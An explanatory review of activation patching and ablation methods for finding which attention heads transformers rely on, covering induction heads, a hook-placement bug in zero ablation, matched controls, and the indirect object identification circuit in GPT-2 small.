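# Activation patching and ablation compared for locating attention heads and training stages in transformers

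## Ways to remove or replace the output of an attention head

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at every position. Attention heads are the units that move information between positions, so that a name early in a sentence can affect a prediction at the end. The heads in each layer work in parallel. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in many of these experiments, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in all.

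Activation patching and ablation test which attention heads a model relies on for a given behaviour. In both, a researcher overwrites a head's output while the model is running, lets the remaining layers finish the computation and measures how the prediction changes. Ablation replaces the output with a value that holds no information about the current text, such as zero or an average. Activation patching replaces it with the output that the same head produced on another, deliberately chosen text. Reading a head's output without changing it gives weaker evidence, because a head can carry information that no later part of the model uses. Researchers can also repeat the experiment on copies of the model saved during training to see when it came to rely on the head. In both methods the researcher has to choose the replacement value, and two reasonable choices can rank the same heads in opposite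 orders.

### What a head reads and writes

At each token position a transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers a few hundred long in small models and tens of thousands long in large ones. The vector starts out as an encoding of the token, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Layers affect one another only by writing to the stream and reading from it. Attention layers alternate with MLP layers, which work on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary.

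A head computes its output in three steps. It multiplies the residual vector at each position j by a matrix W_V, which selects what to carry. It then forms a weighted sum of the results, with attention weights Aᵢⱼ that set how much position i takes from position j. Finally it multiplies the sum by another matrix, W_O, which fixes how the result enters the stream at position i:

output at position i = W_O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_V · xⱼ

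Textbooks usually describe an attention layer as stacking the results of all its heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this matrix splits into one block per head, so the layer's output is a sum with one term per head. A researcher can therefore replace one head's term and leave the other heads in the layer unchanged. Later layers take the altered sum as input, so their outputs also change.

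### Induction heads and checkpoints

Many of the experiments on heads concern induction heads. If token A was followed by token B earlier in a text and A has just come up again, an induction head makes B more likely as the next token. It relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies into each position some information about the preceding token. The induction head attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position into the prediction. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, which a model can't predict from phrases memorised in training. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the attended token (copying).

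Developers save a model's weights at intervals during training. Each saved copy, or checkpoint, is a complete model, so any experiment that works on the finished model also works on a checkpoint. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and ablated heads more than 50,000 times. Early in training, every model with more than one layer went through a short period in which induction heads formed and the model became much better at using context. The researchers measured the use of context as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over examples. A more negative number means that the model's predictions improve more with the additional context.

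A training stage is a period in which a model acquires a particular structure or behaviour. Two changes can occur in the same stage without one depending on the other. Olsson and colleagues therefore rate their evidence on induction heads as strong and causal for small attention-only models, where ablating the heads removed much of the gain from context. For large models, they rate the evidence that induction heads account for most of this gain as correlational. To find out when a model begins to rely on a head, researchers need to intervene at each checkpoint and choose a replacement value for the head's output each time.

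### Putting a number on the change

Training minimizes the loss, which for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, a quarter gives 1.39, and certainty gives 0. The ablation score of a head is the average loss after an ablation minus the average loss before it. The score is positive if the model predicts worse without the head's normal output, and negative if it predicts better.

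Average loss mixes together everything a head does. For a single task researchers look at a single answer. Take the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right continuation is "Mary". One measure is the log-probability of "Mary", which is the loss on that token with its sign reversed. Another is the logit difference:

logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John) = log p(Mary) − log p(John)

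A logit difference of 3 means that the model holds "Mary" to be about 20 times as probable as "John".

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) compare these measures in *How to use and interpret activation patching* and trust the logit difference most. Heads add vectors to the residual stream, and the logits are close to a linear function of that stream, so the contributions of several heads roughly add up in logits. They do not add up in probabilities, because raising one logit by 2 can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Log-probability barely changes once the model is nearly certain, and it does not distinguish a head that favours "Mary" from one that favours names in general. Subtracting the logit of "John" from that of "Mary" cancels any increase the two names share.

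The logit difference can mislead too. When the model is confidently wrong, any damage that makes its prediction less certain will lower the wrong logit and so look like an improvement, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately. They are warier of accuracy for exploratory work, because it stays the same until the top answer changes, and the whole change is then attributed to the component that finally changes the answer. Some studies instead use the KL divergence, which measures how far the whole output distribution has moved. It doesn't distinguish harm from help, and it includes much variation unrelated to the task.

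### Five replacements and what each one takes away

Let a(x) stand for the output of one head on input x, and let D be a reference set of inputs, for instance a sample of ordinary text. The output splits into a constant part and a part that varies with the input:

a(x) = m + d(x), where m is the average of a(x) over D

By construction, d(x) averages to zero over D. If a head added the same vector to the residual stream for every text, its output would equal m and d(x) would always be zero. The head would act as a constant bias and give later layers no information about the text. Those layers might still depend on the vector, since it was always present while they were trained.

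Zero ablation sets the head's output to 0, which removes both the constant part and the varying part. Mean ablation sets it to m, which keeps the constant part and removes the varying part. Resample ablation replaces it with a(x′), the head's output on another input x′ drawn at random from D. This keeps the constant part and replaces the varying part for x with the varying part for x′.

Activation patching replaces a head's output with its output on a chosen prompt instead of a random one. The researcher writes a clean prompt x, which calls for the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt z, which matches x except for the information that decides the answer. The model then runs on x, and the researcher replaces a(x) with a(z). In restoring, which many papers call denoising, the model runs on z and the researcher replaces a(z) with a(x). Patching in the corrupted value tests whether the behaviour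 depends on the head's information, and restoring tests whether that information is enough to bring the behaviour back.

| Method | Model runs on | Replacement value | Change in the head's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | x | 0 | −m − d(x) |
| Mean ablation | x | m | −d(x) |
| Resample ablation | x | a(x′), with x′ random | d(x′) − d(x) |
| Activation patching | clean x | a(z) | d(z) − d(x) |
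| Restoring | corrupted z | a(x) | d(x) − d(z) |

For any measure Y, such as the loss or the logit difference, let Y(x) be its value on a normal run and Y(x; r) its value when r replaces the head's output. The effect of the replacement is Y(x; r) − Y(x). For restoring, the effect is Y(z; a(x)) − Y(z), because the corrupted run is the starting point.

The constant part m appears in only one row of the last column. Activation patching leaves even more in place than mean ablation does, because whatever the head does identically on both prompts cancels. A head that does the same thing on both prompts therefore scores zero, however much the model depends on it for other things. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the components that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the prompt would find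 those that represent the language. Patching between "in the city of" and "in the country of" finds the part that selects which fact about the landmark to recall.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, study how to quantify a component's importance and require that the replacement value convey no information about the current input. They explain that zero, mean and resample ablation all meet this condition. Patching from a matched prompt z does not, because z shares nearly all its words with the original prompt x and the head's output on z, a(z), reflects those words, so patching removes one fact from the head's output and leaves the rest.

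The names of these methods vary from paper to paper. Heimersheim and Nanda list "resample ablation" and "causal tracing" as other names for activation patching, while other work uses them only for particular versions of it. The replacement value and the input the model runs on identify an experiment better than its name does.

### Two heads in opposite order

A simple example shows how much the choice of replacement can matter. Suppose a head's output on input x is a single number a(x), with mean m and variance v across inputs. The model returns this number as its prediction, and the prediction is always correct. If r replaces a(x), the expected squared error is the average of (a(x) − r)².

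- Under zero ablation r = 0, and the average of a(x)² is m² + v.
- Under mean ablation r = m. Only d(x) is lost, and the error is v.
- Under resample ablation the error is the average of (d(x) − d(x′))². The two draws are independent, so their variances add and the error is 2v.

Suppose two such heads are in separate models. Head A has a large constant part and varies little (m = 5, v = 1). Head B has no constant part and varies a lot (m = 0, v = 9).

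| | Zero ablation | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A (m = 5, v = 1) | 26 | 1 | 2 |
| Head B (m = 0, v = 9) | 9 | 9 | 18 |

Zero ablation makes head A look almost three times as important as head B, while the other two methods make head B look nine times as important as head A. All six numbers are correct. Permanently deleting head A, with no other change to the model, should produce an error of 26. But 25 of those 26 units come from the missing constant, and adding a fixed 5 to the model would remove them. If the goal is to find which head supplies information about the input, the answer is head B.

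The same arithmetic applies to a single head at two checkpoints. Suppose its variance stays at 1 while training moves its mean from 0 to 5. Its score under zero ablation rises from 1 to 26, which on a graph would look like a stage in which the model came to rely on the head. The score stays at 1 under mean ablation and at 2 under resample ablation.

The LessWrong post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* describes such a disagreement in practice. It concerns which head drives a feature, meaning a direction in a model's activations that a separate network had picked out. The author had not tried resample ablation and guessed that its result would fall between the other two. In the calculation above, this happens only when v is no larger than m², which is true for head A but not for head B, where resampling gives the largest error of the three.

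Mean and resample ablation agree on the order here because the model only passes the number on. Suppose instead that head B outputs +3 or −3 with equal chance, which keeps the mean at 0 and the variance at 9, and that the next layer squares this value. The model then outputs 9 on every input. Resample ablation can change only the sign of the head's output, which squaring removes, so the error is zero. Mean ablation changes the size too, because it inserts 0, a value the head never produces. The model then outputs 0 instead of 9, and the squared error is 81.

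Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 proposal for testing explanations of how a model works, argues for resampling. When researchers say that a component does not matter for a task, they usually mean that its output holds no information relevant to the task, not that the model would run just as well without it. Replacing the component's output with its output on another, randomly chosen input tests this claim, because the new values have the usual distribution but no link to the current input. Zero and mean ablation test a slightly different model, because they give later layers values that those layers may never have received in training.

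The argument is sound for claims about information, but resampling also adds noise. In the calculation, half of the error 2v is lost information and the other half is noise from the random input. In a language model, the output from another text may push the prediction towards a particular wrong token, and a different draw would push it towards a different token. Averaging over many draws and many inputs helps. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that effects measured on one input at a time vary widely, and therefore treat a component's effect as a random variable rather than a fixed property.

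### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis, a method from statistics, supplies the vocabulary for saying how an effect travels. Its stock example is a drug that acts on a disease directly but also causes headaches, for which patients take aspirin, which acts on the disease as well. Aspirin is the mediator. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, put parts of a language model in the place of the aspirin. Given "The nurse said that", GPT-2 assigned 3.1 per cent to "he" and 22.4 per cent to "she", a ratio of 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man" the ratio rose to 13.1. With x as the original prompt, z as the changed one, Y as this ratio and a as the mediator's output, the effects are:

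- total effect = Y(z) − Y(x)
- direct effect = Y(z; a(x)) − Y(x), where the prompt changes but the mediator keeps its old value
- indirect effect = Y(x; a(z)) − Y(x), where the prompt stays and only the mediator changes

Vig and colleagues divide each effect by Y(x) to make prompts comparable. The indirect effect is what activation patching measures. The direct effect comes from a restoring run, so the effect of restoring equals the direct effect minus the total effect. If the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, patching and restoring therefore give the same number with opposite signs. The effects need not add up this way in a non-linear model, but Vig and colleagues found that they roughly did for gender bias, and called the result surprising.

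Path patching tests single connections between components. Replacing a head's output normally alters the input of every later component, but in path patching only one chosen component receives the altered output, and everything else receives the original. This distinguishes two arrangements, described by Heimersheim and Nanda, that give the same result under ordinary patching: component A may influence the answer only through component B, or it may influence the answer directly while B reads A and strengthens or weakens the signal. In path patching, a head's direct effect is what reaches the logits through the residual stream while all later components keep their original outputs.

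### Where the methods came from

Zeroing heads began with pruning, the search for parts of a network that can be removed without loss of performance. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) multiplied each head's output by a mask of 1 or 0. Of the 96 self-attention heads in the encoder of an English-to-French translation model, only 8 significantly changed translation quality when removed one at a time, and removing 4 of those improved it. The paper also pruned a smaller model after each pass through its training data. In the first two passes all heads mattered about equally, but from the tenth on, up to 40 per cent could be removed while the model kept 85 to 90 per cent of its score. Vig and colleagues (2020) treated heads as mediators, replacing their attention weights with those from a sentence in which "she" had become "he", and found that 10 heads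 in GPT-2 small matched the effect of all 144. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing. It added random noise to the name of a subject such as the Space Needle, which cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 facts, and then restored one clean internal state at a time. The best single state recovered 8.7 points. The paper calls this recovery from the corrupted run the indirect effect. Redwood Research added systematic resampling in the same year, and Geiger (2025) later described patching, mediation analysis, tracing and scrubbing in a single causal framework. Zeroing is still used. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) maps the active heads of reasoning models every 100 training steps and tests the newly active ones by setting their outputs to zero.

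## Zeroing single heads in GPT-2 small on a word-copying task

Zero ablation is the easiest replacement to program, but a small bug can make it alter something other than a head. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) found such a bug in existing code, corrected it, and then zeroed each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small in turn.

In the main task, the model reads four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and should continue with the fourth. After "tree road milk king. tree road milk", for example, the right answer is "king". Huang made 200 such prompts from common English words that GPT-2 encodes as single tokens. An induction head could solve this task. In a second task, also with 200 prompts, the model should give the sum of two numbers between 1 and 20. A head's effect is its ablation score, the fall in the right answer's average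 log-probability when Huang zeroes the head.

### Before or after the output projection

Each head in GPT-2 small computes 64 numbers at every token position. The attention block joins the results of its 12 heads into one list of 768 numbers and multiplies the list by the output projection, the large matrix that Elhage and colleagues split into one block per head. The product, which goes into the residual stream, also has 768 numbers. Setting one head's slice of 64 numbers to zero before the multiplication removes that head's output. Code that zeroes a slice of 64 in the product also runs without an error message, but that slice doesn't correspond to a head, because every number in the product is already a weighted sum over all 12 heads.

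A block with two heads that compute one number each shows the difference. Suppose head 1 computes 2, head 2 computes 1, and the projection forms two outputs:

first output = 1 · (head 1) + 3 · (head 2) = 5

second output = 2 · (head 1) − 1 · (head 2) = 3

Head 1 contributes 2 to the first output and 4 to the second.

| | Outputs | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | (5, 3) | |
| First number zeroed before the projection | (3, −1) | (−2, −4) |
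| First number zeroed after the projection | (0, 3) | (−5, 0) |

Zeroing head 1 before the projection removes exactly what it contributed. Zeroing the first output after the projection removes head 2's share of that output as well as head 1's, and leaves head 1's share of the second output in place.

The standard code makes this mistake easy. Researchers usually intervene with a hook, a function that runs when a chosen part of the model receives its input or returns its output. In Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2*, part of a library through which many researchers load the model, the attention block merges the heads and applies the projection before returning its result, so a hook on the block's output runs too late to zero a single head.

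Huang's corrected version hooks the input of the projection instead. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) zeroed heads at the same place in three other models. The mask that Michel and colleagues used in 2019 is equivalent, because it multiplies each head's own term in the sum. TransformerLens is a library for such experiments, and the recipe in its guide, *The Hook System*, acts on an array that still has a separate dimension for heads, so a head's index selects only that head.

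On the copying task, the effects measured by the faulty and corrected versions are almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057 across the 144 heads), and the five heads with the largest effects in one version are all different from the top five in the other. The lack of overlap is weak evidence, because two random sets of five heads out of 144 would share none about 84 per cent of the time. The correlation is better evidence because it uses all the heads. A head's two scores differ by 0.067 nats on average (the nat is the unit of loss and log-probability under natural logarithms), about twice the average effect of zeroing a head. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, Huang found a correlation of 0.001 and again no overlap.

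A short test can catch the error before an experiment starts. Huang's tests check that the hook zeroes the requested slice of the projection's input and leaves the rest unchanged, and that the model's output returns to its original value after the hook is removed.

### Floor and ceiling effects

GPT-2 small answers 0.0 per cent of the sums correctly, so no ablation can lower its score. On the copying task, it answers 199 of 200 prompts correctly (99.5 per cent). Removing a head can lower this accuracy, but only if it stops the correct word from being the model's top prediction.

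Log-probability can change in both cases. It averages −0.83 on the copying task, equivalent to a probability of about 0.44 for the right word, and −7.44 on the sums, equivalent to about 0.0006. If zeroing a head lowers the probability of the right word from 0.44 to 0.29, a drop of about a third, accuracy may not change. The five strongest heads have an average effect of about this size, so Huang ranked heads by log-probability.

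OLMo 1B completed only 1.0 per cent of Xu's synthetic copying prompts correctly before any ablation, although it was supposed to be able to do the task. Accuracy therefore had little room to fall. When Xu zeroed five heads in the first layer, accuracy dropped to 0.25 per cent, while the loss rose by 1.85 nats.

Continuous measures can mislead too. When Xu zeroed nine heads in Pythia 1B on ordinary text, the logit of the right token fell by 3.00 but the loss rose by only 0.05. Xu's explanation is that later layers partly reconstruct what the missing heads supplied. A simpler explanation is that the logits of the competing tokens fell by nearly as much. The loss on a token is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of all logits, minus the logit of the right token, so the first term must have fallen by 2.95. A shift that all logits share leaves every probability unchanged. The nine heads did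 contribute something, since accuracy fell from 27.9 to 21.1 per cent, but the raw logit exaggerates how much because it includes the shared shift, which log-probability cancels.

### Held-out prompts and matched controls

When a researcher measures 144 heads on a limited number of prompts, some heads rank highest partly by luck, and their effects look larger on those prompts than they really are. Huang split the 200 copying prompts in half before measuring any head, chose the five heads with the largest effects on the first half, and tested them on the second. The five are heads 0, 7 and 10 in layer 0, head 3 in layer 1 and head 0 in layer 11, counting layers and heads from 0.

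Huang then compared these heads with two matched controls. The random control was 1,000 draws of five heads from all 144. The layer-matched control was also 1,000 draws, but each took three of the nine other heads in layer 0 and one other head from each of layers 1 and 11. The layer-matched control accounts for the possibility that zeroing almost any head in the first layers would do similar damage, because all later layers receive that head's output.

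| Heads | Average effect on the second half (nats) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 | 0.353 to 0.474 (95 per cent confidence interval) |
| Random control | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 (middle 90 per cent of draws) |
| Layer-matched control | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 (middle 90 per cent of draws) |

All these figures are averages over heads zeroed one at a time. Huang never zeroed the five heads together, so the experiment gives no estimate of their joint effect. The controls required no further ablations because every head's effect had already been measured, and each draw needed only a new average. None of the 1,000 draws reached 0.412. The p-value is (k + 1)/1,001, where k is the number of draws that reach 0.412, so here p ≈ 0.001, the lowest value that 1,000 draws can give.

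The comparison rules out luck, but it is an easy test to pass. The order of the 144 heads hardly changed between the two halves (a rank correlation of 0.974), and the top five heads in such a stable ranking will beat nearly any random five. Both halves also use the same sentence pattern and pool of words. Michel and colleagues ran a broader test by repeating their single-head ablations on a second dataset from a different domain. The effects on the two datasets correlated at above 0.5, both in their translation model and in a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

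Xu compared each group of heads with five random groups, too few for Huang's formula to give a p-value below 1/6. Xu instead reports how many standard deviations separate a group from its controls, which depends heavily on how much the five controls happen to vary. In OLMo 1B, one group of heads raised the loss by 1.44 nats and was 36 standard deviations above its controls. Another group had a larger effect, 1.85 nats, but was only 1.8 standard deviations above its controls. The controls had a standard deviation of 0.04 nats in the first test and 0.69 in the second. Xu warns against reading the 36 as a sign of a stronger effect.

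### Whether the five heads are specific to copying

A head can matter for copying because it matters for almost every task. Huang tested for this by subtracting the heads' effect on the sums from their effect on copying. The difference for the five selected heads was 0.139 nats. Zeroing one of them worsened performance on the sums by about 0.273 nats, two thirds as much as on copying. Random sets of five heads gave an average difference of 0.011 nats, but they varied so much that the result for the selected heads is not clearly unusual (p = 0.078).

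After committing to report the outcome, Huang ran the experiment once more with 500 prompts per task. Zeroing the selected heads again impaired copying more than either control did, but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274. In DistilGPT2 the difference was 0.492 nats, with p = 0.001, so the test can detect specificity in at least one model. The test is still limited because GPT-2 small cannot add, so the sums measure how much an ablation disturbs its guesses at a number, and because Huang tried no other comparison task.

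The positions of the heads also suggest a general role. The three heads in layer 0 cannot be induction heads, because an induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer. Huang claims only that zeroing the five heads has an effect that recurs on new prompts and is larger than in the controls, not that the heads perform induction.

Part of that effect may come from the replacement value. Huang did not run mean or resample ablation, and lists this among the limitations. Any of the five heads could rank high only because of the constant part of its output, like head A in the earlier example. The LessWrong post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* reports a reversal of this kind in Gemma-2-2B, where zeroing one head reduced the activity of a feature for repeated tokens by 57 per cent, while mean ablation raised it by 7 per cent. The evidence is weak, though, and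 the code printed in the post attaches the mean ablation to the output of the whole attention module, where heads normally no longer have a separate dimension, so it is unclear from the code whether the mean replaced one head's output.

### Ablating five induction heads together

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, ablated heads that behave like induction heads as a group. Wang gave each model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them, and picked the five heads that attended most strongly to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence. In GPT-2 small these are heads 1 and 5 in layer 5, head 9 in layer 6, and heads 2 and 10 in layer 7. None of them is among Huang's five. Unlike Huang, Wang used longer sequences, replaced outputs with their means and chose heads by their attention, so it is unclear which difference explains the mismatch.

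The gain from repetition is the average loss on the first 128 tokens minus the average loss on their copy. When Wang ablated the five induction heads in GPT-2 small, the loss on the copy rose from 0.21 to 7.65 nats, while the loss on the first 128 tokens stayed near 12.5. This removed 60.8 per cent of the gain. Ablating random sets of five heads from the same layers removed a median of 0.5 per cent.

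Wang also ablated a wider group of heads in each model. Using only the weights, Wang calculated how closely the directions each head writes to the residual stream match the directions later heads read, then grouped the heads by these links. The table shows the share of the gain lost when Wang ablated the five induction heads, the group containing most or all of them, and two controls of the same size as that group.

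| Model | Five induction heads | Wider group (number of heads) | Layer-matched control | Control from outside the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 60.8% | 94.7% (30) | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 4.7% | 93.4% (47) | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 3.6% | 108.5% (184) | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 63.7% | 101.3% (32) | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160m | 60.0% | 86.2% (25) | 27.4% | 6.9% |
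| Pythia-2.8B | 41.3% | 97.1% (443) | 90.5% | 2.9% |

A figure above 100 per cent means that the model predicted the copy worse than the first block. The effect of zeroing the five induction heads ranges from 3.6 to 63.7 per cent. Model size does not explain the range, since the largest model falls in the middle. The top figure comes from GPT-Neo, where zeroing random sets of 32 heads also removes most of the gain, and Wang does not count that model as evidence.

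GPT-2 medium and large can evidently still copy without their five strongest induction heads, perhaps because backup heads take over. Wang's breakdown of the group in GPT-2 small shows how ablating heads one at a time can miss such redundancy. Ablating head 11 in layer 4, which attends to the preceding token, removes 1.9 per cent of the gain. Ablating the group's 24 other non-induction heads removes 13.5 per cent, but ablating all 25 together removes 72.9 per cent. A ranking like Huang's would place head 11 low, although copying depends heavily on it once the other 24 are gone.

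Large groups make matched controls hard to find. In Pythia-2.8B the group contains 443 of the model's 1,024 heads and more than half of the heads in each of 17 layers, so those layers do not have enough other heads to fill a control set. Wang filled the gap with 222 heads from the group itself, and this control destroyed 90.5 per cent of the gain, almost as much as the group did. A control of 443 heads from outside the group destroyed only 2.9 per cent, but it did not match the group layer by layer, so differences in layer could account for some of the gap between the two results. Overlap is a much smaller problem in GPT-Neo, where only 2 of the 32 heads in the layer-matched control come from the group. That control still destroyed 97.1 per cent of the gain, which Wang attributes to a fragile residual stream, with 43 per cent of its variance in a single dimension.

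## The indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small

Ranking heads by ablation score does not show how they work together. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced one behaviour of GPT-2 small back from the output towards the input and found 26 heads that account for most of it. Researchers call such a set of components, or of connections between them, a circuit, and by 2024 this one had become the most studied in any language model. (This is not the Wang who ablated groups of induction heads in 2026.)

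### The task and its three-name version

In indirect object identification (IOI), the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A simple rule solves the task: collect the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with common first names in two orders. The example has the order ABBA, where A is Mary, B is John, and the last A is the answer. Swapping the first two names gives BABA. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 between the right name and the other, and ranked the right name higher 99.3 per cent of the time.

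The corrupted version uses three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to". The next word should still be a name, but no name occurs twice, so the prompt doesn't determine which one. Wang and colleagues also used such prompts to compute the averages for mean ablation. Averages over the original prompts would have kept the information that one name is repeated, because all of those prompts repeat a name and averaging preserves the part of a head's output that is constant across prompts. They averaged each template separately, since the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another.

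### Path patching in four runs

Path patching tests the connection from one head, the sender, to a receiver, which can be the final residual stream or the query, key or value input of another head. A head computes a query at the position that takes in information and a key at each position it can read from, and it attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query. The value is the information it moves from those positions.

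Wang and colleagues ran the model four times for each pair of prompts:

1. They ran the original prompt and stored the output of every head.
2. They ran the three-name prompt and stored the outputs there too.
3. They ran the original prompt again, but gave the sender its output from the three-name prompt and froze every other head at its output from run 1. The MLP layers computed as usual. They stored the input that the receiver would have had in this run.
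4. They ran the original prompt once more with nothing frozen, inserted the stored input at the receiver, let all later components respond, and read off the logit difference.

Freezing the other heads in run 3 blocks every route from sender to receiver that passes through a third head. The change in the logit difference between run 1 and run 4, averaged over more than 200 prompt pairs, measures the connection between sender and receiver. When the receiver is the final residual stream, run 4 is unnecessary because run 3 already produces the logits. The direct effect measured this way is slightly broader than the one defined earlier, because it includes routes through MLP layers.

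Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from single connections to any set of paths through a model. They rewrite the model so that each path from input to output has its own copy of the input. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their result to the stream:

output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x occurs four times, once for each path, so the copies can have separate labels:

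output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

Suppose f₀ doubles its input, f₁ passes its input on unchanged, the original input is 1 and the other input is 3. The output is normally 6. Replacing the output of f₀ everywhere changes both x₁, the path from f₀ straight to the output, and x₃, the path from f₀ through f₁, and gives 14. Changing either path alone gives 10. Ordinary patching measures the total effect of 8 but cannot show that half of it passes through f₁.

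Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reverse the test. Wang and colleagues patched the connection they were interested in and looked for a change. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues name the paths that supposedly matter, patch all the others, and expect the output to stay the same. Their score compares the average change that remains with the change from patching every path under study:

proportion explained = 1 − (average change with the unimportant paths patched) / (average change with all paths patched)

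They tried this on induction heads in a two-layer model without MLP layers. In the usual account, an induction head gets its keys from a previous-token head and its queries and values straight from the tokens. These paths explained only 28.2 per cent of the heads' effect on the loss. The figure rose to 73.5 per cent after they added paths through other first-layer heads, matches over several tokens, and one induction head's tendency to copy words that often recur. The usual account therefore gets some of the paths right but leaves out most of what these heads do on ordinary text.

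### The heads in the circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the logits. They first patched the direct path from each head to the logits and identified five heads in the last three layers. They then looked for the heads that feed into the queries of those among the five that raise the correct name's logit, then for the heads that feed into these, and so on back to the first layer. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from 0, and the examples refer to the prompt about Mary and John.

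| Type | Heads | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first |
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about "John" to the next position |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from the second "John" to the token after the first |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Pass on that "John" is a repeat and turn the name movers away from it |
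| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Mostly replace the name movers after an ablation |

Several of these heads also appeared in the copying experiments. Heads 4.11, 5.5 and 6.9 are among those that the 2026 study of induction heads ablated together. Head 0.10 is one of Huang's five heads. On ordinary text it mostly attends to the current token, but when that token is a repeated name it attends to the earlier occurrence. This may partly explain why zeroing it impairs copying.

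The S-inhibition heads could signal which name is repeated or where it first stood. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in these heads' outputs from prompts with other names, with the names in swapped positions, or both. The logit difference came out close to

2.31 · (position signal) + 0.99 · (name signal)

where each signal is 1 if it matches the original prompt and −1 if it is reversed, and the name signal is 0 if the name is unrelated. The position matters more than twice as much as the name. Reversing the position alone was enough to make the model favour "John", with a logit difference of −0.99.

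Wang and colleagues exploited the role of repetition to mislead the model, adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small then ranked the wrong name higher on 23.4 per cent of prompts, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence mentioned John again instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the increase.

### Testing the circuit by ablating everything else

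To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues kept each of the 26 heads at the token positions where they had found it active, and mean-ablated all other pairs of head and position. They left the MLP layers intact. The logit difference fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87 per cent of it, a measure called faithfulness. The circuit contains only 1.1 per cent of all such pairs.

A circuit can be highly faithful but incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour decided by a majority vote among identical components. Any majority of them reproduces the result exactly, so a faithfulness test does not reveal the others. Similarly, a smaller circuit without the backup and negative name movers came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did.

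Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the two logit differences. The gap between them was small when they removed heads at random or removed all heads of one type. But a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. By this test, the model contains components outside the circuit that can do the task.

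### Varying the test

The 87 per cent also depends on details of the ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, define an ablation by six choices:

| Choice | Options | Test by Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads, a head's separate inputs, neurons or learned features | Heads |
| Component | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
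| Replacement value | Zero, noise, a mean, or the output from another input | Mean |
| Token positions | All, or only specified ones | Specified |
| Direction | Damage a clean run, or restore a corrupted run | Damage a clean run |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies and found seven different combinations. They then changed the IOI test one detail at a time, scoring each version by the percentage of the full model's logit difference that remained.

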